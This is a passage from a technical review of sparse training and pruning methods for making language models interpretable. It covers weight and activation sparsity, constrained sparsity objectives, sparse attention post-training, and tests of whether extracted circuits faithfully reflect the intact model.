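| Start with a low learning rate and raise it (warm-up) | First 1% of training | Critical for stability at high learning rates |
| Cap the overall size of the gradient | Root mean square of 1 | Essential for stable training |
| Tighten the limit gradually | First 50% of training, or 80% for the largest, sparsest models | Substantially easier optimisation |
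| Raise the learning rate as weights disappear | Proportional to 1 ÷ √(nonzero weights) | Gradual tightening brings no benefit without it |
| Keep at least four weights per neuron | Throughout training | Higher loss, unclear effect on readability |

The fourth rule gives a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand a learning rate about 32 times as high as that of a dense model at the same point in an ordinary schedule. Such large steps may be needed because a weight at zero can return only by becoming larger in magnitude than a surviving weight in a single update. But large steps also make spikes in the loss more likely, which would explain why the cap on the gradient matters so much.

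Because of a programming error, the embeddings and biases went from dense to sparse within a fairly small number of steps in the middle of training, instead of gradually. The researchers left the error in because correcting it made the models very slightly less accurate and less readable. They also tried schedules that tightened the limit within the first few steps, and some of these reached a similar final loss. The slow schedule may therefore be unnecessary, and dropping it could save compute because it keeps the model largely dense for much of the run.

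Many neurons still die during training. Gao and colleagues expect that better ways to restart dead neurons would help, and they think their procedure could also explore more arrangements of nonzero weights.

### Why zeros don't save computation

In principle, a model with 99.9% of its weights at zero needs only a thousandth of the multiplications that a dense model of the same size does. Graphics processors can't take much advantage of this because they do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time. When the nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix, almost every number in a block is zero, and the processor multiplies the zeros anyway.

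The alternative is to use the processor's general-purpose units, which can handle scattered numbers one by one. On the H100, a common chip for AI, these units perform about 60 trillion operations per second, and the block units perform 989 trillion. Skipping the zeros should save time once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it saved time below 1%, since fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time.

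Training requires three matrix multiplications of about equal size per layer. One computes the layer's output, one passes gradients back to the previous layer, and one computes the gradient for each weight. The first two use the sparse weights, but the third multiplies activations by gradients, and both are mostly nonzero. Even if the first two took no time, training would be at most about three times as fast.

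The training program has to compute gradients even for the zero weights, because it uses them to decide which weights should return. For each weight, it stores the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages for Adam. A model with 1.9 billion weights therefore needs room for about 7.6 billion numbers during training, even if only a few million weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues tried storing the averages only for the most important weights, but this noticeably hurt training. They judged that faster programs would slow down their research, so they left most of these savings for later.

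In Drori's tests, his code ran about three times as fast as Gao and colleagues' code, so some of the slowdown is avoidable. But Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models can't be as efficient as dense ones even on specially designed chips, because such a chip needs extra space for wiring that can connect any weight to any input.

### The limit at tens of millions of weights

Gao and colleagues could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They still listed this as a challenge in the abstract when they presented the work at the ICML conference in 2026, and Barez and colleagues described the situation the same way in November 2026.

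Larger sparse models exist, but they are less sparse and are trained on narrower tasks. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million weights to predict the next step in short logic proofs. They used the same rule of keeping the largest weights, but set only 25% to 90% of all weights to zero. Even the sparsest model has about 42 million nonzero weights.

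With 75% of the weights at zero, the model kept strong accuracy when the training proofs all had a similar format. When Sheng and Fu added proofs with longer names, more distracting information or a different order, average accuracy fell, especially at 75% sparsity. One explanation is that a sparse model has less capacity to learn varied proofs. But every model trained on 5 billion tokens, so broader data also meant fewer examples of each format. Training longer on the broader data would help separate these two explanations.

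The models in the scaling experiment have at most 14.8 million nonzero weights, while GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Sparse models are unlikely to match the leading systems, so in a short post about the work, Gao hopes instead to build a fully interpretable model of moderate ability, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, and learn from it how language models work in general. Such a model would be useful only if dense models rely on similar circuits. There is weak evidence that they do. The same tokens tend to be easy or hard to predict for both sparse and dense models, about as consistently as for two dense models with different random starts.

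### Bridges to a dense model

A second approach leaves a dense model unchanged and trains a sparse one to imitate it step by step. Gao and colleagues connect the two models with a pair of bridges before every attention block and every block of neurons. One bridge translates the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and the other translates them back.

The training objective for the sparse model and its bridges has several parts:

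- the usual cross-entropy on Python code
- the error in translating activations in each direction
- the difference between the dense model's predictions and those of a hybrid that starts with dense blocks and switches to sparse ones
- the same difference for a hybrid that starts sparse and switches to dense

The hybrids matter because two models can give the same answers while computing them differently. If any sparse block can continue a calculation that the dense model started, the two models must at least represent information in compatible ways at that point. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 256 combinations of sparse and dense blocks. Training uses only the combinations with a single switch between the two models, because trying all of them would take too long.

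Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on two tasks. The first was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and they found a channel in the sparse model that recorded whether that mark was single or double. They gave the models a string that opened with a double mark, set this channel to its value for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change had a weaker effect on the second task, which was to decide whether a line of code should end with a colon.

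Bridges don't reduce the dense model's accuracy, because it keeps all its weights. But those weights are as hard to read as before, so a person reads the sparse model instead. The two experiments show that a channel in the sparse model can identify a direction that matters in the dense one, but not that the dense model reaches its answer through the same steps. Gao and colleagues also picked the channels by hand.

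One proposal for reducing the resources needed is to train the sparse partner on only a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception. This partner might need far fewer nonzero weights than one that covers everything the dense model can do.

### Limiting active neurons instead of weights

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of nonzero weights. For each token, the program calculates the activation of every neuron in a layer, keeps the K largest and sets the others to zero.

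They trained 35 small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each has five layers and 256 channels, and each layer has between 256 and 16,384 neurons. The number of active neurons was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. They fitted the final loss on unseen stories with the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. A layer about 2.3 times as wide would bring it back down:

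8^(0.015 ÷ 0.038) ≈ 2.3

The formula fits the overall pattern well, but its errors are not small compared with the effect of K. For the model the researchers studied most closely, with M = 32 and K = 8, it gives a loss of 1.44, while the actual loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the predicted effect of going from 64 active neurons to 8. All 35 models had the same random start, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the error is due to chance.

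To measure readability, a language model looked at the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote a description. It then used the description to guess whether the neuron would be active on 20 new examples, half of which were active. Guessing at random gives a score of 0.5. The scores are averages over 100 neurons:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active neurons | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|
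| Smallest dense model | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The third row is important because a wider model might have had clearer neurons even without the limit. Width seemed to help a little, but most of the improvement came from the limit. One neuron in the sparse model responds to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

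Very wide layers with few active neurons waste some of their width. In the most extreme model, with 16,384 neurons per layer and eight active, 22.9% of the neurons were dead, even though the program restarted inactive neurons every 1,000 steps. The researchers therefore chose a model half as wide for their main tests, in which 3.5% were dead.

They also searched for the smallest group of neurons that could reproduce at least 95% of the model's probability for a particular next word. Fifty neurons or fewer were enough for 15 of 16 prompts, and the median was 12. These groups are small, but their weights are not sparse. Each neuron has 256 incoming and 256 outgoing weights, so 12 neurons have more than 6,000, compared with nine edges in the circuit for quotation marks. Limiting active neurons makes it easier to say when a neuron matters, but it does not bring the weights on irrelevant inputs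 to zero.

Zero activations are easier to turn into faster programs than zero weights. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, added an L1 penalty on activations to the cross-entropy loss. More than 99% of the activations in the penalised layers went to zero, with a negligible effect on performance in other tests. With specially written programs, models with billions of weights ran up to 20.5% faster and trained up to 21.9% faster. The aim was speed, and we can't tell from the results whether the neurons became easier to understand.

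### Equal loss is not equal cost

Both groups compare a sparse model with a dense one of about the same loss. This is a sensible way to test readability, since a weaker model might have simpler circuits just because it has learned less. But the comparison doesn't show the extra resources the sparse model needed to reach that loss.

In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the sparse model has 8,192 neurons per layer and the dense model with the same loss has 1,024. Across five layers, the sparse model's neurons have 21 million weights and the dense model's have 2.6 million. The sparse model also needs about four times as many multiplications per token in these layers, even if it skips every zero afterwards, because it has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest.

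We can use the fitted formula to estimate what the extra width would have achieved without the limit on active neurons. Under this formula, making a layer eight times as wide lowers the loss by about 8% when the number of active neurons stays the same, which would reduce the smaller dense model's loss from 1.47 to about 1.35. The dense model of full width would probably do better still, because the number of its active neurons isn't limited. We therefore estimate that, at equal width, the limit raises the loss by at least 0.1.

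Korznikov and colleagues suggest that highly sparse models may not have to sacrifice performance, and point out that mixture-of-experts models already expand their layers 8 to 64 times without a proportional rise in computation. Those models save computation by choosing a few blocks first and then calculating only the neurons in them, so a model that has to calculate every neuron before choosing doesn't get this saving.

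The gap is much wider for weight sparsity. If a sparse model needs at least 100 times as much compute to match a dense one, then a fair comparison at a fixed compute budget would use a dense model trained with 100 times as much compute as the original dense model. That model would have a considerably lower loss.

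## Can sparsity be maximised under a fixed accuracy limit?

With a penalty or a hard limit on nonzero weights, the programmer chooses how strongly to push for sparsity and finds out afterwards what it did to accuracy. A constrained objective reverses this. The programmer sets the highest acceptable loss, τ (tau), and training removes as many connections as it can without exceeding it:

minimise the number of connections, subject to loss ≤ τ

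In the two-weight example used for penalties, dropping the smaller weight raised the loss by 0.08. If τ is 0.05 above the best possible loss, both weights stay, and if it is 0.1 above, the smaller one is dropped. A weight on an always-black pixel is dropped at both limits, because removing it doesn't change the loss. As with an L0 penalty, the weights that stay don't shrink.

Setting τ takes more care when some inputs are noise. A dense network that has partly memorised its training set may have a lower training loss than any network that ignores the noise could reach. Setting τ to that loss would force training to keep weights on the noise. Measuring the loss on new data avoids this, as does using so much data that the network sees most of it only once.

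### The multiplier

Gradient descent can't follow a constraint directly, so the method builds it into the objective with an adjustable number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

max over λ > 0, min over the weights, of: connections + λ × (loss − τ)

Here λ multiplies the loss, whereas in earlier sections it multiplied the penalty on weights. A large λ therefore means weak pressure for sparsity. Removing one connection improves the objective only if it raises the loss by less than 1/λ.

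Training alternates between two kinds of step. One changes the weights to lower the objective, and the other changes λ to raise it. When the loss is above τ, raising λ raises the objective, and when the loss is below τ, lowering λ does. A simple update with step size s is

new λ = old λ × exp(s × (loss − τ))

Suppose τ is 2.29, s is 10 and λ starts at 100. With made-up losses, including a sudden spike, six updates give:

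| Loss | New λ | Loss increase worth accepting to remove one connection |
|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 61 | 0.016 |
| 2.26 | 45 | 0.022 |
| 2.29 | 45 | 0.022 |
| 2.40 | 135 | 0.007 |
| 2.32 | 182 | 0.005 |
| 2.28 | 165 | 0.006 |

The pressure for sparsity rises while the loss is below the limit τ. After the spike, the pressure falls to a quarter of its peak, and it starts to rise again only when the loss is back below τ.

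A fixed penalty of the right strength could often produce the same network, but with the constraint nobody has to guess that strength. The loss limit τ is easier to choose because the dense model's loss is an obvious reference point.

### World models with known links

In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) applied this method to world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment. Their transformer represents each object as a token and determines at every moment which objects can influence which. Training was too sensitive to the strength of a fixed penalty, and a strong one removed every connection. They therefore minimised the expected number of paths between objects, with τ set to the error of a fully connected model. They started λ at a high value so that the model learned to predict before it began losing connections, and they averaged the error over recent steps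 to keep λ steady.

Two of their environments are simulations in which the correct links are known. Two distant balls, for instance, have no link until they are about to collide. This makes it possible to count the links that a model gets wrong:

| Environment | Prediction error, dense | Prediction error, SPARTAN | Wrong links, dense | Wrong links, SPARTAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 8.83 | 8.60 | 6.37 | 1.51 |
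| Balls, ladders and cannons | 265.5 | 246.6 | 6.29 | 1.17 |
| Road traffic | 0.51 | 0.52 | 10.6 | 6.84 |

A dense transformer has every possible link, so Lei and colleagues counted only links with attention above a threshold, which they chose to give the dense model its best score. For traffic, the reference links are people's opinions about which vehicles matter. When the researchers removed vehicles that people considered irrelevant, the dense model's error changed by 33% and SPARTAN's by less than 22%.

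This is unusually direct evidence that the method can remove irrelevant links and keep useful ones. But the simulations are a favourable case, because they contain few objects and the model receives a separate image of each.

### Closing attention links in a trained language model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) applied the same objective to language models that had already finished ordinary training. They released the paper in December 2025 as *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* and later renamed it *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. Their method makes attention links sparse rather than weights. A link carries information from one token to another through one attention head, and each layer has several heads in parallel.

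Every link has a gate, which opens with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−query · key))

The gate opens 0.7% of the time when the product is −5 and 99.3% of the time when it is 5. The program opens or closes each gate at random with these odds, then multiplies the ordinary attention weight by 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. As with the random gates for L0, training reduces the sum of the opening probabilities, which is the expected number of open links. The gates use the model's existing queries and keys, so they add no weights.

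Draye and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 small. For OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, they trained only an adapter, a set of smaller matrices that modify the existing weight matrices. They also trained both models to match the original models' predictions, which made training more stable.

| Model | Length of text | Loss before | Limit τ | Loss after | Links open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
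| GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The two percentages are hard to compare because the texts differ in length. If we count only links from a token to itself or an earlier one, a GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible links and about five are open, so at most tokens the head passes on nothing. An OLMo head has about 131,000 possible links and 580 open ones, or slightly more than one per token.

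OLMo's loss spiked about 100,000 steps into its 400,000-step training run. The multiplier then reduced the pressure for sparsity, and the model recovered. The rule didn't prevent the spike, but a fixed penalty would have stayed at full strength throughout it. Training took about two weeks, on eight H100 processors for OLMo and one for GPT-2.

This method does little for someone who wants to read the weights, because the weight matrices remain dense. It can stop an irrelevant token from passing on its content in a particular text, but the token may still have some effect. Softmax includes its score when dividing attention among all the tokens, so a token behind a closed gate can change how much the others contribute. Its content can also travel through a third token in another layer. *SPARTAN* penalises such indirect paths, whereas Draye and colleagues count only the links within each layer.

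### Fewer heads in each circuit

To find a circuit, Draye and colleagues replaced each head's activations with those from a slightly altered prompt and measured how much the prediction changed. They then kept heads in order of importance until these accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to copy earlier text, compared with 61 for the original. On other tasks, such as completing the documentation of a Python function, the original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads and 5.4 to 97 times as many links as the sparse ones.

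The circuits have fewer links partly because most links were closed, so the number of heads is better evidence of simpler circuits. In one exception, when the researchers ranked heads by their average importance over a whole task, sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original to choose a year later than the one in the prompt. They suspect that it uses different circuits for different examples. A small circuit for one sentence may therefore be a poor guide to how the model handles the task in general.

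They also traced how features, patterns in the activations that stand for something recognisable, affect one another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Skipping closed links cut the computation time for each prompt from several hours to several minutes.

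A link to a token's position isn't necessarily a link to the word there, because earlier layers have already mixed in information from other words. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, by Meister, Lazov and colleagues, found only a weak relationship between words and the internal representations at the same positions, under both sparse and dense attention.

### Why an equally accurate sparse model might exist

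Many models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The condition loss ≤ τ defines such a set, and the constrained objective is to find its sparsest member.

Suppose two inputs are identical and the best predictions require their weights to add up to 2. Weights of (1, 1), (1.5, 0.5), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all give the same predictions, but the last two use only one input. A large network has a lot of this redundancy, so it may have a sparse solution that loses little or no accuracy.

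Attention seems to be especially redundant. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, kept only the 64 strongest links for each token in Qwen3-1.7B and removed the other 87.5%. Without retraining, perplexity rose only from 11.52 to 11.57.

But the Rashomon argument doesn't guarantee that a sparse model exists. If the label is the sum of 100 independent inputs, each with a variance of 0.01, removing each input adds 0.01 to the mean squared error, so a tolerance of 0.05 allows only five removals. Even where a sparse solution exists, training may not find it. There may also be several sparse solutions with the same loss that suggest different explanations, as (2, 0) and (0, 2) do. Any sparse solution that training finds is a new model, so it shows one way to do the task but not how the dense model did it.

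### Do the gates find the links that matter?

Aquino-Michaels found a reason to doubt that open links are always the important ones. The experiment added small trainable gates to a transformer with 31 million weights and compared them with gates that stayed random. The figures are perplexities, and the dense model's was 37.3:

| What was trained | Learned gates | Random gates |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and model together | 48.7 | 49.8 |
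| Gates only | 37.3 | 46.9 |

With the model's other weights frozen, the gates could learn which links mattered. When those weights were also trained, they adapted to whatever links they received, and learning the gates brought little benefit. In Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage of learned gates fell from 31.6 to 6.9 perplexity points as the number of trainable layers rose from 0 to 8 out of 28.

These gates had their own weights and were trained toward a fixed number of links, so the result may not apply to Draye and colleagues' method, where the gates share the model's queries and keys. Still, they also trained the gates and the model together. Retraining the same models with an equal number of randomly chosen links would show how much the choice of links matters.

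### Other ways to make a trained model sparse

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) concentrates one behaviour at a time, such as making a verb agree with its subject, instead of sparsifying the whole model at once. The method minimises the number of connections between the model's attention heads and neuron blocks, while letting accuracy on the task fall by at most 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text rise by at most 5%.

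In each round, the program cuts the 30% of connections that seem least important, then trains an adapter to restore the original model's predictions. It enforces both limits without a multiplier. If the result breaks either one, the program undoes the round and tries a cut half as large. Senthil Kumar chose this rule because accuracy often stays flat through many cuts and then collapses after one more, and a gradual penalty might allow that collapse.

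In tests of four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion weights, the circuits were smaller than the best ones found without retraining in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without changing any weights gave circuits 7.4 times as large. This fits the Rashomon argument, since small changes to the weights led to much sparser solutions. But concentrating one behaviour didn't simplify the other three, so each would need its own adapter. The procedure also doesn't always find the sparsest circuit. Senthil Kumar tested every possible subset of connections in 19 small circuits and found that 11 could not be reduced further. In the worst case, the procedure had kept 12 connections where 3 were enough.

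*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. It fixes the total number of nonzero entries and minimises the error in the layer's output on sample text. Inputs that are always zero don't affect this error, so dropping the weights on an always-black pixel would not increase it. A version that uses no sample text is fitted to reproduce every weight equally well, including irrelevant ones. At high sparsity, this version stayed closer to the original matrix but predicted text less accurately.

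Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2, leaving 26.8 million nonzero entries in place of about 85 million weights. This gave a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after they adjusted the nonzero values. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but needed 2.9 billion tokens instead of 21 million. At this moderate level of sparsity, starting from a trained model evidently takes much less training. The comparison doesn't show how much accuracy either model lost relative to dense GPT-2, or whether the advantage would hold if only one weight in a thousand were nonzero.

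### How much accuracy is lost?

Draye and colleagues closed more than 99% of the attention links in GPT-2 and OLMo with a small loss of performance. GPT-2's perplexity rose by about 2%, from 32.5 to 33.1, and OLMo's by about 5%, from 9.4 to 9.8. They describe their method as making attention sparse "without sacrificing performance" and write that they set τ to the original model's loss, but the limits for both models were slightly higher.

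The GPT-2 comparison may also understate the loss in accuracy. The sparse model had extra training on 64-token passages from OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's original training data. Ordinary training on the same passages might have brought the dense model below 3.48, so the fairest comparison would be with a dense model given the same extra training.

Draye and colleagues also tested their sparse OLMo model on some of the benchmarks that OLMo's developers had used, and their chart shows it scoring close to the original. That is better evidence than the average loss alone, because a model can get much worse at a rare skill with little change in the average. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens rises from 1 to 6, the average rises by only 0.005, a tenth of the increase that OLMo's limit allowed.

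The objective doesn't penalise rare skills disproportionately, because the links they need are rarely open and so add little to the count. But it doesn't protect skills that the training text never exercises. For example, the training passages for OLMo were 512 tokens long, so the objective did nothing to preserve links to tokens further back than that.

The choice of text matters for the same reason. In Senthil Kumar's experiments, perplexity stayed within 5% of the original on the text used to enforce the limit, but rose by a median of 9% on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles that the program had not used. A stricter objective could set a separate limit, with its own multiplier, for each skill or kind of text, but someone would still have to list in advance every ability the model should keep.

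## Are the sparse models readable, and are the readings true?

Even when a network stays accurate with very few weights, a reader can misunderstand how it works. They might describe every part of a small circuit correctly while the intact network gets its answers in another way. We therefore need to check whether a person or a language model can describe the parts, and whether the descriptions match what the intact network computes.

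### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested readability at the level of single weights, by asking whether a short rule could predict where a given weight matters. They sampled weights from the neuron layers of two sparse models and two dense ones. The sparse models were a Python model from Gao and colleagues, with about 99% of its weights at zero, and a story model from Drori, with about 98% at zero. The dense models were Drori's dense story model, which has the same architecture as the sparse one, and Pythia-70m, a small general language model.

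A language model writes each rule as a short Python function. Its input is the positions that account for 90% of the change in predictions when the program removes the weight, with eight tokens on either side. One rule for a weight in the Python model applies when the current token is "import" or "from". The program tries up to 100 rules per weight and keeps the best.

A rule's score is the smaller of two numbers: its recovery, and 1 minus the recovery when the weight is on only where the rule doesn't apply. A random rule that covers 40% of the text would score about 0.4. The limit on how much text a rule may cover keeps the scores of random rules to at most about 0.5, well below the pass mark of 0.75.

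Still, the best of 100 rules may fit one piece of text by luck. The share of weights that pass falls as the test gets stricter:

| Model | Same text | One new stretch of text | Reliably, over ten new stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

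When tested on new text, the sparse story model is about six times as readable as the dense one. Without that test, the dense model would look more than half as readable as the sparse one. The scores are also more reliable in the sparse models, where 85% to 90% of the variation between weights persisted from one stretch of text to another, compared with 47% in Pythia.

Weights with a large effect are easier to describe. Among those whose removal raises the average loss by at least 0.0001, roughly a quarter pass in the sparse models. The dense models have hardly any weights with an effect that large, because they spread their computation over many more weights. The test changes one weight at a time, so it can miss computation that several weights share. If two weights do the same job, removing either one may change very little.

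The percentages depend on which language model writes the rules. Replacing it changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger language models found more rules that passed. The ranking of the four models stayed the same, so the sparse models' advantage is better established than the 15% figure.

### What the rules leave out

The test may undercount readable weights, because most of its rules check a single token or its immediate neighbour. One weight in the circuit that closes quotation marks matters when the text is still inside a string, which the current token alone doesn't reveal. The best rule for this weight scored −0.98 when rules could look only at the current token, and 0.83 when they could look back up to eight tokens. Other weights may fail the test because Python functions of this kind can't easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

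To learn what a weight contributes as well as when it matters, a person still has to look at its sign and the neuron it feeds. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this for a neuron in the sparse story model that is most active on verbs of speech. It has 86 nonzero input weights. They examined the 20 with the largest effects; the other 66 had effects too small to measure. Some of the 20 raise the neuron's activation on "said" and "whispered", while others lower it on "thought" and "believed", which might otherwise activate it too. Someone who looked only at when the neuron is active would call it a speech-verb detector and miss the weights that lower its activation.

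They also argue that the zero weights need no explanation, so most of the weights in a sparse model are already accounted for. This is true of the number of weights, but the nonzero weights perform all of the model's computation and still need explaining.

### Pruning can find a circuit for nonsense

The rules for single weights have an advantage over circuits because testing them leaves the rest of the network intact. To find a circuit, researchers switch off almost everything else, which may change how the remaining parts behave.

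Drori's replication found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models, and the circuits looked readable. Drori then checked whether they matched the intact models. One task was to continue a phrase such as "when Leo ran," with "he" or "she". In an altered version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a pattern the model had no reason to learn. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "right" word over 95% probability.

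The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size does carry some information. But finding a small circuit doesn't prove that the model was already using it. Pruning can't change the weights, but there are more than 10⁶⁶ ways to choose which 30 nodes to keep from 2,000. Drori points to earlier work in which image networks with random weights performed well when a suitable subset of their parts was kept.

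One circuit for the ordinary pronoun task shows how a reading can go wrong. In the intact model, an attention head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no queries or keys, so the same head attends equally to all the tokens. The circuit still works because its remaining values are large on names and almost zero elsewhere. Someone who read only the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, but the intact model clearly does find it.

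Individual nodes can also change their role. In one circuit, a node separated questions from statements after pruning, but in the intact model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. The same can happen in dense models, so checking that a circuit's parts are still present doesn't show that they still do the same job. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the smallest weights. All 26 attention heads in a well-studied circuit for choosing between two names stayed in place, but the heads that normally favour the right name now favoured the wrong one, and accuracy on the task was 17.7%.

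### A hundred runs, different circuits

Drori's most worrying result came from repeating the search. The prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". In the prompts used for pruning, one name was always male and the other female. A circuit could therefore solve the task properly, by using the first name's gender, or it could use the opposite of the second name's gender. The two strategies give different answers only when both names have the same gender.

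The intact model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it can't have relied mainly on the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders were the same. These circuits used a different strategy from the intact model's, so they would have misled anyone who used them to predict its behaviour.

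*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls part of this problem circuit non-uniqueness, meaning that two different circuits both keep nearly all of the full model's performance on a task. Drori's circuits differed more seriously, because they also behaved differently on new prompts. Including prompts with two names of the same gender would have ruled out the wrong strategy here, but in general someone would have to think of the missing case in advance.

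All 100 runs used the same pruning settings, which Drori chose through a separate search. Other settings might produce fewer bad circuits, so we can't infer from the results how often pruning fails in general. Drori also says the results show a flaw in the pruning method, not in sparse training.

### How a pruned circuit can cheat

Part of the explanation is a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Just before the final layer, the model divides its channel values by their overall size. Suppose this size is 10 in the intact model and a few nodes contribute 1 towards the right word. After the division, they contribute 0.1. If pruning removes most of the other nodes and the size falls to 2, the same nodes contribute 0.5. They now appear able to do the task alone, although they supplied only a small part of the answer in the intact model.

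Drori tried to prevent this by dividing by the intact model's sizes during pruning. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so some of the earlier circuits' compactness came from the rescaling. When both names had the same gender, the new circuits did better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this change doesn't reliably make circuits faithful.

The result also depends on what replaces the activations of the removed nodes. Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits than the method of Gao and colleagues, who freeze each removed node at its average value. Drori later thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the simple pronoun task would have needed about 100 more nodes. Choosing the method that gives the smallest circuit can favour the one that distorts the model most.

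Another common method replaces activations with those from a similar prompt that has a different answer. Gao and colleagues found that this gave good scores more easily but left out parts of the calculation. In one of their tasks, each pair of prompts uses the same variable name, so swapping activations between them doesn't affect the nodes that carry the name. The method would treat these nodes as unnecessary even though the model needs them. Freezing nodes at their average over ordinary code removes the name, so those nodes have to stay in the circuit.

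### Harder tests

A researcher who replied to Drori had seen similar failures in other work and attributed them to cancellation. For example, two nodes might add 5 and −5 to the score for a word. Together they don't change the score, but removing only the second raises it by 5. With thousands of nodes to choose from, pruning can find a set of removals that produces almost any answer.

The researcher proposed removing random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them at once. A circuit that depends on one exact set of removals would then fail most of the time. A stricter version searches for the subset that does the most damage. This can be too strict, because the search may exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit. To prevent this, the program must choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts.

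*Causal scrubbing*, which Gao and colleagues use as a standard, is also more demanding. If a researcher says that a node is irrelevant, replacing its activation with one from any other text should make no difference, and neither should swapping two activations that the researcher says mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass. In early tests, even the requirement for irrelevant nodes was much harder to meet than a test that replaces activations with their averages. They also adjust the scale and offset of the final scores after pruning, and aren't sure this is justified in general.

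Removing only the circuit from the intact models did badly damage performance on the task. This rules out a circuit made of nodes that the model doesn't need, but not one whose nodes do a different job after pruning. The activation-sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues shows why it is useful to test whether a circuit is both sufficient and necessary. With 20 neurons per circuit, 14 of 16 circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word, but removing the circuit cut that probability at least fivefold in only 11 of the 16. For some prompts, other neurons could evidently produce much of that probability without the circuit, so the circuit was enough to make the prediction but was only part of what the model used.

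### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

The most convincing evidence from Gao and colleagues is that their reading of one circuit predicted mistakes nobody had looked for. The circuit determines whether a Python list should close with one square bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A second head tests whether this average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list.

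Suppose the model counts each opening bracket as 1 and every other token as 0, and that the second head's threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But after 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, so the model should wrongly predict a single closing bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list should cause the opposite mistake.

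The unpruned sparse model made both predicted mistakes. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, so dense models may count brackets in a similar way to the sparse one. This test avoids the main problem with pruning because the researchers used the circuit to make the prediction but checked it in the intact model.

The reading is still a simplification. It leaves out 59 of the pruned circuit's channels and neurons, and the researchers rescaled two channels by hand to compensate for parts they had removed. We know it describes something real about the model, but not whether readings of more complicated circuits would be as accurate.

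### Was it necessary to change the training?

If an ordinary model already contains sparse parts, there may be no need to train a sparse one, but deleting weights alone doesn't seem to expose those parts. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a trained vision transformer until 70% of its weights were zero made its circuits larger. In one model, the circuits' share of all nodes rose by an average of 3.75 percentage points when the smallest weights were removed, and by 1.46 points with a method that also considers the size of each weight's inputs. The increase was clear in only two of the four pruned versions of this model, but none of these results suggest that zeros alone make the computation simpler.

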